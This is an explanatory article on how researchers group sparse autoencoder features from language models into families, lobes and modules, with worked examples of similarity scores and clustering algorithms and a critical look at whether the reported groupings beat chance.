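# Grouping sparse autoencoder features into families, lobes and modules

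## What are sparse autoencoder features, and why group them?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It is meant to rewrite that activity as a short sum of parts that a person can hope to understand. Each part is a feature, with a firing strength and a direction, and the full set of features that one autoencoder has learned is its dictionary. Dictionaries range from hundreds of features to tens of millions. Some features in a dictionary fire in the same texts, some point in nearly the same direction, and some seem to share a task. Several lines of research now try to use these relationships to sort features into well-defined groups, and to establish whether the groups exist in the language model or only result from the method used to study it.

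### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which later layers use and modify. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

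The usual explanation begins with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. Superposition is the further idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Storing concepts this way causes interference, because a concept that is present also produces a weak signal for every concept whose direction overlaps with its own.

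The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two concepts stored in one number. Let concept A add 1 to the number and concept B subtract 1. A positive value then means A and a negative value means B. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on only one input in ten thousand. Recovering the concepts requires a non-linear step, such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A purely linear readout leaves half the variance of each concept unexplained, however rare the concepts are.

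### From an activation to a list of features

If superposition is right, the interesting directions are unknown and do not line up with neurons. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from a large sample of activations. Write x for an activation with n numbers and f for the list of m firing strengths, where m is usually much larger than n. Then:

Encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + c

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

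Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. Column i of D is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. The loss penalizes reconstruction error and, with weight λ, the firing of features.

An example with three features in two dimensions shows this. Let the decoder directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). They form a triangle with 120 degrees between any two, which is one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in small trained networks. Let the encoder use the same three directions, with no offsets. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder gives 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction. The activation (0.5, 0.87), which is d₁ + d₂, is harder to reconstruct. The encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, ReLU sets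 the −1 to 0, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43). The right two features are active, but at half their strength, and the squared error is 0.25. If all three features were present equally, their directions would cancel to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no features.

The number of features that fire on a token is called L0. It is 1 for the first activation above and 2 for the second. In real dictionaries, L0 is tiny compared with the total number of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

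The penalty in the loss (an L1 penalty, in the jargon) is only a stand-in for L0, and it has a side effect. In the first example above, with λ at 0.1, the perfect answer of 2 costs 0.2, while a firing strength of 1.95 costs slightly less. Training therefore shrinks every strength below its proper value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and used the TopK rule instead:

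f = TopK(E(x − c))

The rule keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose L0 directly. Squared error remains the main training target. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the rule gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and they used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses the rule to avoid the same shrinkage.

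A dictionary can achieve low error with few active features without having found meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the whole space with features, but would have no structure worth studying. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and the same uncertainty applies to any group of features.

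A transcoder is a close relative with a different target. Where a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, a transcoder reads the activation that enters a block of neurons (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) and learns to produce what the block puts out. This makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. In the account that Shi and colleagues give of work by Dunefsky and colleagues, the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, if j is already active, is

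fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and eⱼ is the encoder row of the later one. The first factor changes with the text. The second is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights, and where it is negative, feature i pushes feature j down. With ordinary autoencoders the path runs through the block's own non-linearity and no such fixed number exists.

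However, this number describes the transcoder, and it describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it well. It also takes the attention patterns, which the model uses to move information between tokens, as given. Reports conflict on how good the imitation is. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, whereas the paper introducing Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries, found them worse at all six layers it compared in Gemma 2 2B.

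### Why one feature at a time is awkward

The most obvious difficulty is the number of features. About 12 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. A person reading one feature a minute, without sleeping, would need more than twenty years to read them all.

Much of that reading would be repetitive. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary studied by Braun and colleagues in which 593 features clustered around a single direction. Scrambling the activation along that direction, from the second token onwards, hardly changed the model's output, and an autoencoder trained partly to preserve the output used only two features for it. But near-duplicates are not always redundant, and merging them on sight can lose real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues found three features that all seemed to fire on base64, a way of writing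 data as letters and digits. On closer inspection, one favoured letters, another digits, and the third base64 that encoded ordinary text.

Other features make little sense alone. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues looked for a simple two-valued property, the order in which two names appear in a sentence. Shi and colleagues report that it was spread over at least ten features, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. Some concepts also have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for only about 60% of them. The activations may still represent the others, since a model can identify a thing by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

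It is also unclear whether a single feature is a basic unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features could describe every coloured shape, but two would have to fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can hold nine features, one for each coloured shape, so that only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Someone who saw only the "blue square" feature could not tell that it is related to "blue circle" by colour and to "red square" by shape.

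### The early maps

Bricken and colleagues found the first sign that features come in groups when they plotted the decoder directions from dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features in two dimensions. They used UMAP, a technique that tries to keep near neighbours near. The features for base64 formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script and many others. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also mapped features from a far larger model, and measured closeness by the angle between directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. An immunology feature was surrounded by clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with a more distant cluster for legal immunity.

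Toy models had led people to expect that related features would point in different directions. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on concepts that always appeared together, the concepts took perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring directions only if there was not. In a network with ten dimensions and two bundles of ten such concepts, the members of each bundle ended up nearly perpendicular to one another. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the toy models had left out the effect of features on predictions. In a real model, related features tend to support similar predictions as well as firing in similar places. For example, any feature that fires on a full stop should raise the chance of a space and a capital letter. They suggested that these shared effects would pull the features' directions together, producing "denser and more structured superposition".

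The maps showed only a few selected neighbourhoods, and nobody had yet compared them with what chance would produce. They establish that the pattern exists in some places, but not how general it is or what it means.

### Is the arrangement part of superposition at all?

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel makes the more radical argument that the placement of feature directions carries information the superposition hypothesis leaves out. Mendel's test of understanding is whether one person could explain an activation space to another in words, well enough for the second to build a working equivalent. Superposition provides a list of features and the rule that activations are sums of them. It puts almost no constraint on where each direction goes, requiring only that the directions be nearly perpendicular or, at most, that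 their arrangement reflect which features are correlated. Mendel argues that a space rebuilt from this description would be less useful to the model than the original. Handing over the decoder matrix would fix the copy but explain nothing, just as handing over the model's weights would explain nothing.

There are three kinds of evidence. Features for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, which is more structure than closeness alone would imply. Maps of features show rich structure, whereas they should show only random scatter if the features were a complete explanation. When a feature splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, the new features' directions stay close to the original's.

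This argument succeeds against a random arrangement, which the maps alone rule out, but it is weaker if correlations determine the arrangement. Shi and colleagues describe later toy models by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another, and clusters and circles appear under a tight bottleneck or a common form of regularisation. If correlations in the data are enough to produce an ordered circle, the circle doesn't prove that superposition needs replacing. Researchers would still have to show that the circles and clusters in language models arise this way.

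Mendel also argues that, under either outcome, a group of features could accurately summarise the data without being part of the model. In a space where the distance between two sentences measures their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats will fall near sentences about other boats and other blue things, so anyone who looks for clusters will find them. These clusters follow from how the space is organised and what people write about, and they need not be the units in which the space works.

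### Families, lobes and modules

Researchers mean different things by a group, and an example helps to keep them apart. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that fires on bugs in code, among them misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. Forcing it to fire strongly on correct code made the model invent an error message. Such a feature could belong to a group of any of these kinds:

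- A **feature family** is a group within one dictionary made up of a general parent and more specific children, as if this feature were the parent of separate features for misspelt names and for division by zero.
- A **lobe** is a large group of features that fire in the same kinds of document, found without using their directions, such as the lobe for code and mathematics that Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, identified in the model Gemma 2 2B.
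- A **module** is a group whose members interact more with one another than with the rest and which acts as a unit when researchers intervene on it, as if the features that detect a bug and those that produce the error message worked together and could be switched off together.

Knowing that two features share one kind of group tells us little about whether they share another. The bug feature might share a lobe with a comment-layout feature without ever influencing it, and a module might include features from several families. Records of which features fire, and when, are enough to define a lobe, but identifying a module or claiming that two groups compete requires evidence about the model's computation.

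## How do researchers decide that two features belong together?

Researchers first compute a similarity score for every pair of features. They then treat the features as nodes of a graph, draw an edge between any two whose score is high enough, and run an algorithm that divides the graph into groups. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, too many to inspect by eye, so a poor choice at either step can go unnoticed.

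### Scores for pairs

Decoder cosine similarity compares the directions of two features and needs no text:

cos(i, j) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity of two features is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with many dimensions, random directions usually have a cosine close to 0. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained dictionaries on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells whose activations have 1,152 numbers. The absolute cosine between two features averaged 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions. A cosine of 0.5 in such a space is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

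Researchers compute the other common scores by dividing a body of text into N blocks and counting the blocks in which one feature fires (a), the other fires (b), and both fire (c). The table shows the results of the usual formulas for three pairs of features, with N = 10,000. In the related pair, one feature fires in 400 blocks, the other in 500, and both in 200. The unrelated pair has the same frequencies, but both features fire in only 20 blocks, the number expected by chance (4% of 500). In the nested pair, one feature fires in 50 blocks, and the other fires in 1,000 blocks, including all 50 of those.

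| Score | Formula | Related | Unrelated | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | c / (a + b − c) | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Dice | 2c / (a + b) | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Overlap | c / min(a, b) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | (N − a − b + 2c) / N | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
| Conditional probability | c / a and c / b | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.05 and 0.04 | 1.00 and 0.05 |
| Phi coefficient | (cN − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b)) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.21 |
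| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(cN / ab) | 3.3 bits | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |

Simple matching counts every block in which neither feature fires as an agreement. Because sparse features rarely fire, even the unrelated pair scores 0.914, higher than the nested pair's score. Overlap gives the nested pair a perfect score, while Jaccard gives it a score near zero because the two features fire at such different frequencies. Conditional probability is the only score here that depends on the order of the pair. In the nested pair, the more common feature always fires when the rarer one does, but the rarer one has only a 5% chance of firing when the more common one does. This makes conditional probability useful for finding general parent features and their specific children.

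Only the last two scores correct for chance. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Pointwise mutual information measures how many times more often than chance two features fire together, on a scale where each extra bit doubles the ratio. It is a poor measure of how much of their firing the features share. The related and nested pairs both fire together ten times more often than chance. Two features that fired in exactly the same 1,000 blocks would get the same score, although their phi would be 1. Pointwise mutual information also inflates the scores of rare features, so two features that each fire once, in the same block, score 13.3 bits.

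Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, faced the same problem when they grouped a model's own neurons instead of dictionary features. Neurons that often matter will often coincide, even if they are unrelated. The researchers therefore used a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a joint count exceeds the count expected by chance. The related pair in the table has a z-score of about 42. On ten times as much text with the same proportions, phi would stay at 0.42 while the z-score would more than triple, so a z-score measures confidence in a link more than its strength. The researchers required a z-score of at least 8 and at least five joint occurrences. About 430,000 neurons form some 92 billion pairs, and if the counts followed a bell curve, a z-score threshold of 5 would let through roughly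 26,000 of them by chance.

All the scores in the table ignore how strongly a feature fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use firing strengths in a score they call activation similarity:

ρ(i, j) = E[fᵢfⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²])

Here E is the average over inputs. If every firing has the same strength, the related pair scores 0.45 and the unrelated pair 0.04, because this score also does not subtract the overlap expected by chance. Suvorikova and colleagues mainly compare features from different dictionaries, but the formula also works within one. They prove that activation similarity and decoder cosine do not limit each other, so either can be 1 while the other is 0, even if the reconstruction is perfect. For example, two features could share a decoder direction while one fires only on English text and the other only on French, and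 two features with perpendicular directions could fire on exactly the same tokens.

Other researchers score pairs of features by their effects on the model's output, or fit an Ising model. This tool from physics can distinguish direct links between two features from links that run through a third.

### What counts as "together"

These counts all depend on the window, the stretch of text in which two features must both fire to be counted as firing together. Kendiukhov used a window of a single position. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens, and counted a feature as firing only if its strength exceeded 1.

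Suppose each feature in the table's related pair fires at most once per block, one on a dollar sign and the other on a company name. Phi is 0.42 when counted over blocks. The two features never fire on the same token, so when counted over tokens, phi is slightly below zero and pointwise mutual information is minus infinity. Counting over tokens groups features that combine in a single activation, while counting over blocks groups features that suit the same subject or kind of document. Neither result is wrong, but the two kinds of group are not interchangeable.

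Long windows also inflate scores that don't correct for chance overlap. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire in 92% of 256-token blocks. Two unrelated features like this have a Jaccard similarity of 0.005 when counted by token and 0.86 when counted by block, while their phi is 0 in both cases.

### Cutting the graph

The simplest method keeps only the edges above a threshold and treats each set of features that remains connected as a group. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this to a dictionary for the language model Mistral-7B, with an edge between two features when their decoder cosine is at least 0.5. The weakness of this method is that it can chain dissimilar features into one group. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so if a second feature lies 60 degrees from the first, and a third lies 60 degrees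 further in the same direction, all three are grouped together even though the first and third are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5.

Other algorithms use all the edges at once. A small graph can illustrate this. Features A, B and C all have edges to one another, as do D, E and F, and one more edge joins C to D, so the graph is two triangles connected by a bridge.

Spectral clustering, in the basic form that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, describes, gives each node a number and tries to make the numbers of linked nodes similar. It minimises the sum, over all edges, of

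wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)²

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge and yᵢ the number for node i. Giving every node the same number costs nothing but separates nothing. The best alternative, with numbers that average zero and have a fixed overall size, is proportional to 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1 for A to F. The sign separates the triangles. For k groups, the algorithm takes the k best solutions, which are eigenvectors of a matrix known as the graph Laplacian. These give each node k coordinates. A standard method, k-means, then places k centres among the nodes and assigns each node to the nearest. The researcher has to supply k.

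Modularity, usually written Q, scores a finished division, so an algorithm can search for the number of groups as well as their members. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, calls its maximisation one of the most sensitive detection methods. In the form that Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, use, it is the sum over groups of

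l/M − (d/2M)²

where M is the number of edges in the graph, l the number inside the group, and d the total number of edge ends at the group's nodes. The first term is the share of edges inside the group. The second is the share to expect if the edges were random but every node kept its number of edges. For the two triangles, M is 7, and each triangle has l = 3 and d = 7. Each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. A single group of six has Q = 0, and moving D into a group of its own reduces Q to 0.19.

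Finding the highest Q takes too long on large graphs, so researchers use shortcuts. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every node alone, moves nodes to whichever group raises Q most, merges each group into a single node, and repeats. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) showed in *From Louvain to Leiden* that when a node linking two halves of a group moves away, the halves can remain in one group without any connection between them. In their experiments, up to 16% of groups were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm tries to split each group before merging it, and they prove that its groups are always connected.

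Leiden has a resolution setting, γ. In one common version it maximises the sum over groups of

l − γn(n − 1)/2

where n is the number of nodes in the group. The setting acts as a threshold for density, the share of possible edges that exist. There are nine possible edges between the two triangles and only one exists. If γ is below 1/9, Leiden therefore returns one group of six. Between 1/9 and 1 it returns the triangles, and above 1 it returns six single nodes.

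Modularity has no such fixed threshold, and the groups it favors depend on the rest of the graph. If the two triangles were in a graph with at least 25 edges, merging them would raise Q, even if none of the other edges touched them. According to *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011), the method also splits large groups, and avoiding both biases at once seems virtually impossible.

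Leiden and spectral clustering normally put each feature in exactly one group, although a feature may have several roles. They also favour dense groups, but a family of one parent and nine children has only 9 strong links out of a possible 45 if the children rarely fire with one another. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore uses spanning trees to find families, since a spanning tree needs only enough links to connect the members.

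### Would the algorithm find groups anywhere?

When researchers set the number of groups in advance, the algorithm returns that many, even if the data doesn't naturally divide that way. For example, spectral clustering has to break up a triangle to divide the six-node graph into three groups. When Li and colleagues set the number of lobes to two, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English text. When they set it to three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Both divisions are easy to interpret, but neither shows how many lobes there are.

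Letting the algorithm choose the number does not solve this. *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) reports that modularity maximisation found at least two groups in every randomised network with about ten nodes or more. Guimerà and colleagues calculated what happens in a random graph with 200 nodes and a 2% chance of an edge between any two. A random division into seven groups would have about 8 edges inside each group, but the best division has about 36, and its Q is close to 0.5. That is higher than the score of the two triangles, even though this graph has no built-in groups. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some of them score well by chance. A value of Q therefore means little without the value for a random graph to compare it with. Even then there is no final test, because the problem is not well posed, as *20 years of network community detection*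 (2022) points out, and people mean different things by a community.

Kendiukhov used the Leiden algorithm to group the features in each layer of Geneformer, and found 6 to 12 groups per layer, covering at least 96% of the live features. The high coverage comes with the method, because Leiden places every node in a group. Kendiukhov argues that the grouping is not trivial, because random firing would give a connected but undifferentiated graph, but modularity maximisers find groups in random graphs too. Better evidence is that the groups in the first layer correspond to known biology, such as the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism.

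The most direct check is to shuffle the data. Moving each feature's firings to random blocks preserves its frequency but removes any tendency to fire with other features, so real groups should score higher than groups from the shuffled data. If they do, the co-occurrence is real, though it may come from the mix of documents rather than from anything in the model. Li and colleagues instead permuted cluster labels, and separately replaced the decoder directions with random ones, to test whether lobes match the arrangement of directions better than chance. Such a test can show that they match, but not that the number of lobes is right.

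Shilov and colleagues built a graph of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, with an edge between two neurons if they repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They then measured coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one group of neurons passes a causal test. A group passes if removing it changes the prediction, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers preserves the prediction. In a run with a million prompts, the groups covered 9.94%. When the researchers randomly swapped neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same, coverage fell to 2.91%. Membership therefore matters, although the shuffled groups still had almost a third of the original coverage.

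They also tested the groups from their main run, which used ten million prompts, on new text. The groups covered 10.28% of the new prompts and 10.21% of the original ones, so they were not specific to one sample. The choice of resolution made a much larger difference. The best single setting covered 5.74% of the new prompts, the best six together covered 10.28%, and all fourteen covered 10.37%, so using only one setting would have missed almost half of what the method could find.

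A last check is to repeat the work with other random seeds. Restarting k-means tests only the final step. Training a new dictionary from a different starting point is a much stricter test, because the features themselves may change.

### Comparing features by the words around them

The scores above depend on the directions of features or when they fire. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, instead compare the networks of words around each feature's firings, so two features can be similar without ever firing in the same text. They studied 2,048 of the 24,576 features in a dictionary for GPT-2 small, using about 79,000 tokens of generated text in 13 styles, such as code, web addresses, emails and Japanese.

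Each feature gets its own graph. The nodes are the 30 tokens that occur most often in the windows of text around the feature's stronger firings, and an edge joins two tokens that appear together at least three times in those windows. Each node's label records how often its token co-occurs with the others, but not which token it is. Over three rounds, each label becomes a weighted average of the labels around it. Two features are similar to the extent that their label histograms match, and k-means sorts the features into ten clusters.

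To judge the clusters, the researchers labelled each feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, according to the characters in its top tokens. They then measured purity, the share of features whose label is the most common one in their cluster. About 75.4% of the features are symbolic, so a single cluster containing everything would score about 0.754. Decoder cosine also scored 0.754, and the graph method scored 0.760, less than one percentage point higher. Two methods simpler than the graph method scored higher still. Comparing how often each top token occurs scored 0.854, and the Jaccard similarity of the sets of top tokens scored 0.839.

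Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues base their case for word graphs on one of ten clusters. In that cluster, 52% of features are alphabetic, while the other nine clusters are mainly symbolic. Grouping features by decoder cosine produces no mainly alphabetic cluster. The alphabetic cluster disappears when the researchers remove the edges from the word graphs, so the edges do contribute something. But comparing token frequencies also produces alphabetic clusters, with a higher purity of 0.749. The test favours token frequencies because its labels come from the same top tokens, and it cannot show whether word graphs capture anything that token counts miss.

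The stability checks are also weaker than they look. Ten restarts of k-means gave almost identical purity, but all used the same dictionary and similarity scores. Changing the window, the number of tokens and the edge threshold moved purity between 0.655 and 0.812, a much wider range than the gap between the graph method and decoder cosine. A run on Python code reused the similarity scores from the original text and only dropped 18 features that did not meet the selection criteria on Python, so it was almost guaranteed to produce similar clusters. Its agreement with the original clusters was 0.944, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance.

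## Do features that fire in the same texts also point in similar directions?

The early maps placed features for related subjects near one another, but the researchers who drew them chose which neighbourhoods to show. Li and colleagues devised a test that didn't depend on choosing neighbourhoods. They grouped features by the documents they fire in, ignoring their directions, and then checked whether features in the same group also point in similar directions. They were thinking of the brain, where neurons that process sound, for example, sit together in the auditory cortex.

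### Finding and naming the lobes

The dictionary, from Gemma Scope, has about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and an average of 41 fire on each token. Li and colleagues took up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large public text collection. They cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of features fired in the same block. They then turned the counts into similarity scores and ran spectral clustering. Of the five scores they tried, phi gave the lobes that best matched the features' directions.

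The Pile records what kind of source each document came from, and Li and colleagues used this to name the lobes. They ran 10,000 documents through the model and noted, for each block, which lobe had the largest share of its features firing. With three lobes, they named one for code and mathematics, one for scientific papers, and one for dialogue, which included chat comments and parliamentary proceedings. With two lobes, each contained roughly half the dictionary. All five scores produced a lobe for code and mathematics, so that lobe does not depend on the choice of phi.

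The names describe the groups but are not evidence that the division is meaningful. Features grouped because they fire in the same documents are bound to favour some kinds of document over others, so most divisions made this way would be easy to name.

### Two tests against chance

In one test, Li and colleagues clustered the features a second time, using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the two divisions agreed. Mutual information is how much knowing a feature's group in one division tells you about its group in the other. The adjustment subtracts the amount expected by chance. Identical divisions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. For comparison, they also computed the score after shuffling the labels of the direction-based clusters.

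The other test used logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates groups with a flat boundary. Li and colleagues trained it on the directions and lobes of 80% of the features, then used it to predict the lobes of the remaining 20% from their directions alone. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each lobe, so that always guessing the larger lobe would score no better than chance. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions.

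The real data scored 954 standard deviations above the shuffled labels and 74 above the random directions. Li and colleagues concluded that the lobes are not a statistical fluke.

### How large is the effect?

Like the z-scores for pairs of neurons, these figures measure confidence more than the size of the effect. Li and colleagues do not print the scores, but their plots show an adjusted mutual information of about 0.06 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.8. Random directions gave a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, the same as guessing between two lobes, so the plotted scores seem to be for the division into two lobes.

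A score of 0.06 is a weak match. If both divisions cut the dictionary exactly in half, it means that they agree on about 64% of the features, when unrelated halves would agree on 50%. The figure of 954 is so high mainly because the dictionary is large. For N features and two equal halves, the scores of shuffled labels have a standard deviation of about

1 / (√2 × N × ln 2)

For 16,000 features this is about 0.00006, which puts a score of 0.06 roughly 950 standard deviations above zero. With 1,600 features, the same 64% agreement would be only about 95 standard deviations from chance, although the lobes would match the directions just as well. The result for 16,000 features is also only about 37 standard deviations from chance when measured as the share of features on which the two divisions agree.

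The classifier shows a larger effect. Its accuracy of 0.8 means that a feature's lobe can usually be predicted from its direction. The two tests give different results because the classifier learns from the lobe labels and can search all 2,304 dimensions for the boundary that best separates the lobes, while clustering by direction ignores the labels and finds the strongest division among the directions, whether or not it matches the lobes. Together, the results suggest that directions carry information about lobes but that the main divisions among directions are not between lobes. Li and colleagues also tried many more clusters, up to about a thousand, and the mutual information still reached only about 0.2.

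An appendix to the paper gives evidence that doesn't depend on the lobes. For each feature, Li and colleagues found the features closest to it in direction and computed phi for each pair. These pairs had higher values than random pairs, so nearby features do tend to fire in the same blocks. The difference was clearer in layer 12 than in layer 0.

### Crystals and a cucumber

The lobes are the middle of three scales in the paper. At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for "crystals", sets of four features that form a parallelogram or trapezoid. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern would form one if the step from Austria to Vienna ran parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. Among dictionary features, they found mostly noise. In the model's activations for pairs of words, they found that irrelevant differences, especially word length, were distorting the shapes. Removing these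 differences with linear discriminant analysis made the shapes much cleaner, but some improvement was to be expected because the method looks for the dimensions that best separate known groups of word pairs. At the largest scale, the cloud of feature directions is stretched unevenly, with variance that falls roughly as a power law from one dimension to the next. They call this shape a "fractal cucumber". The fall is steepest in the middle layers, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 against about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24, and the middle layers are also the most clustered. The pattern is much weaker in the model's activations than in the dictionary's directions, so the autoencoder may be partly responsible for it.

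### What beating chance leaves open

Random directions are a weak comparison because earlier maps had already shown that feature directions are not random, so almost any grouping related to meaning should beat them. Shuffling labels one feature at a time also treats every feature as separate evidence. Dictionaries can contain many near-duplicates, such as the 593 features that Braun and colleagues found around a single direction. If a set like that falls on the same side of both divisions, one coincidence is counted hundreds of times. Allowing for this would make the figure of 954 standard deviations much less impressive, though it would not reduce it to zero. A more demanding comparison would use a dictionary trained on a network with random weights that had processed the same text. If that dictionary's lobes matched its directions equally well, the match would not be due to what Gemma had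 learned.

Li and colleagues also chose the number of lobes by hand. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups features from Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B by their activity over whole sentences, and compares candidate numbers of groups by three criteria. The first is the gap statistic, which measures how much tighter the clusters are than those the same algorithm finds in data without structure. The second is how highly experts, assisted by a language model, rate the descriptions of the groups, and the third is how rarely two groups receive the same description. This is better than choosing by hand, but the last two criteria favor groups that are easy to describe, which may not be the groups the model uses.

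Spectral clustering also puts every feature in a lobe. But Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most features fire independently, and only a small fraction form clusters that fire together more often than expected by chance.

A more serious problem is that counting which features fire together in blocks of 256 tokens largely groups them by topic. Li and colleagues call their lobes functional, by analogy with brain imaging, but they did not test how switching off or changing a lobe affects the model's output. Their experiment shows that features that fire on the same topics have somewhat similar directions.

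### Compression can produce the same pattern

Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. One possible explanation is that compression alone produces it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of words into a few hundred numbers and then rebuild the lists. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. These networks stand in for the language model, not for a sparse autoencoder, and their advantage is that the true features, the words, are known in advance.

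Each word i gets a direction wᵢ in the compressed space. If fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the rebuilt value is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other words. That sum is the interference, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise. For words that appear together, it can help. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the presence of one raises the rebuilt value of the other, and since they often do appear together, this is usually correct. The offset bᵢ and the ReLU remove most of the false alarms. The word "Beatles" shows how far this can go. On its own, the network could hardly rebuild it at all. In real passages it did much better, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

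When the compressed space had 200 dimensions, the word directions formed visible clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The penalty favors solutions that rely on correlations, because they can use smaller weights. Keeping 10,000 words apart and filtering out the interference requires directions of length close to 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. In the ideal case, a solution that relies on correlations needs a total of only 800, the number of dimensions.

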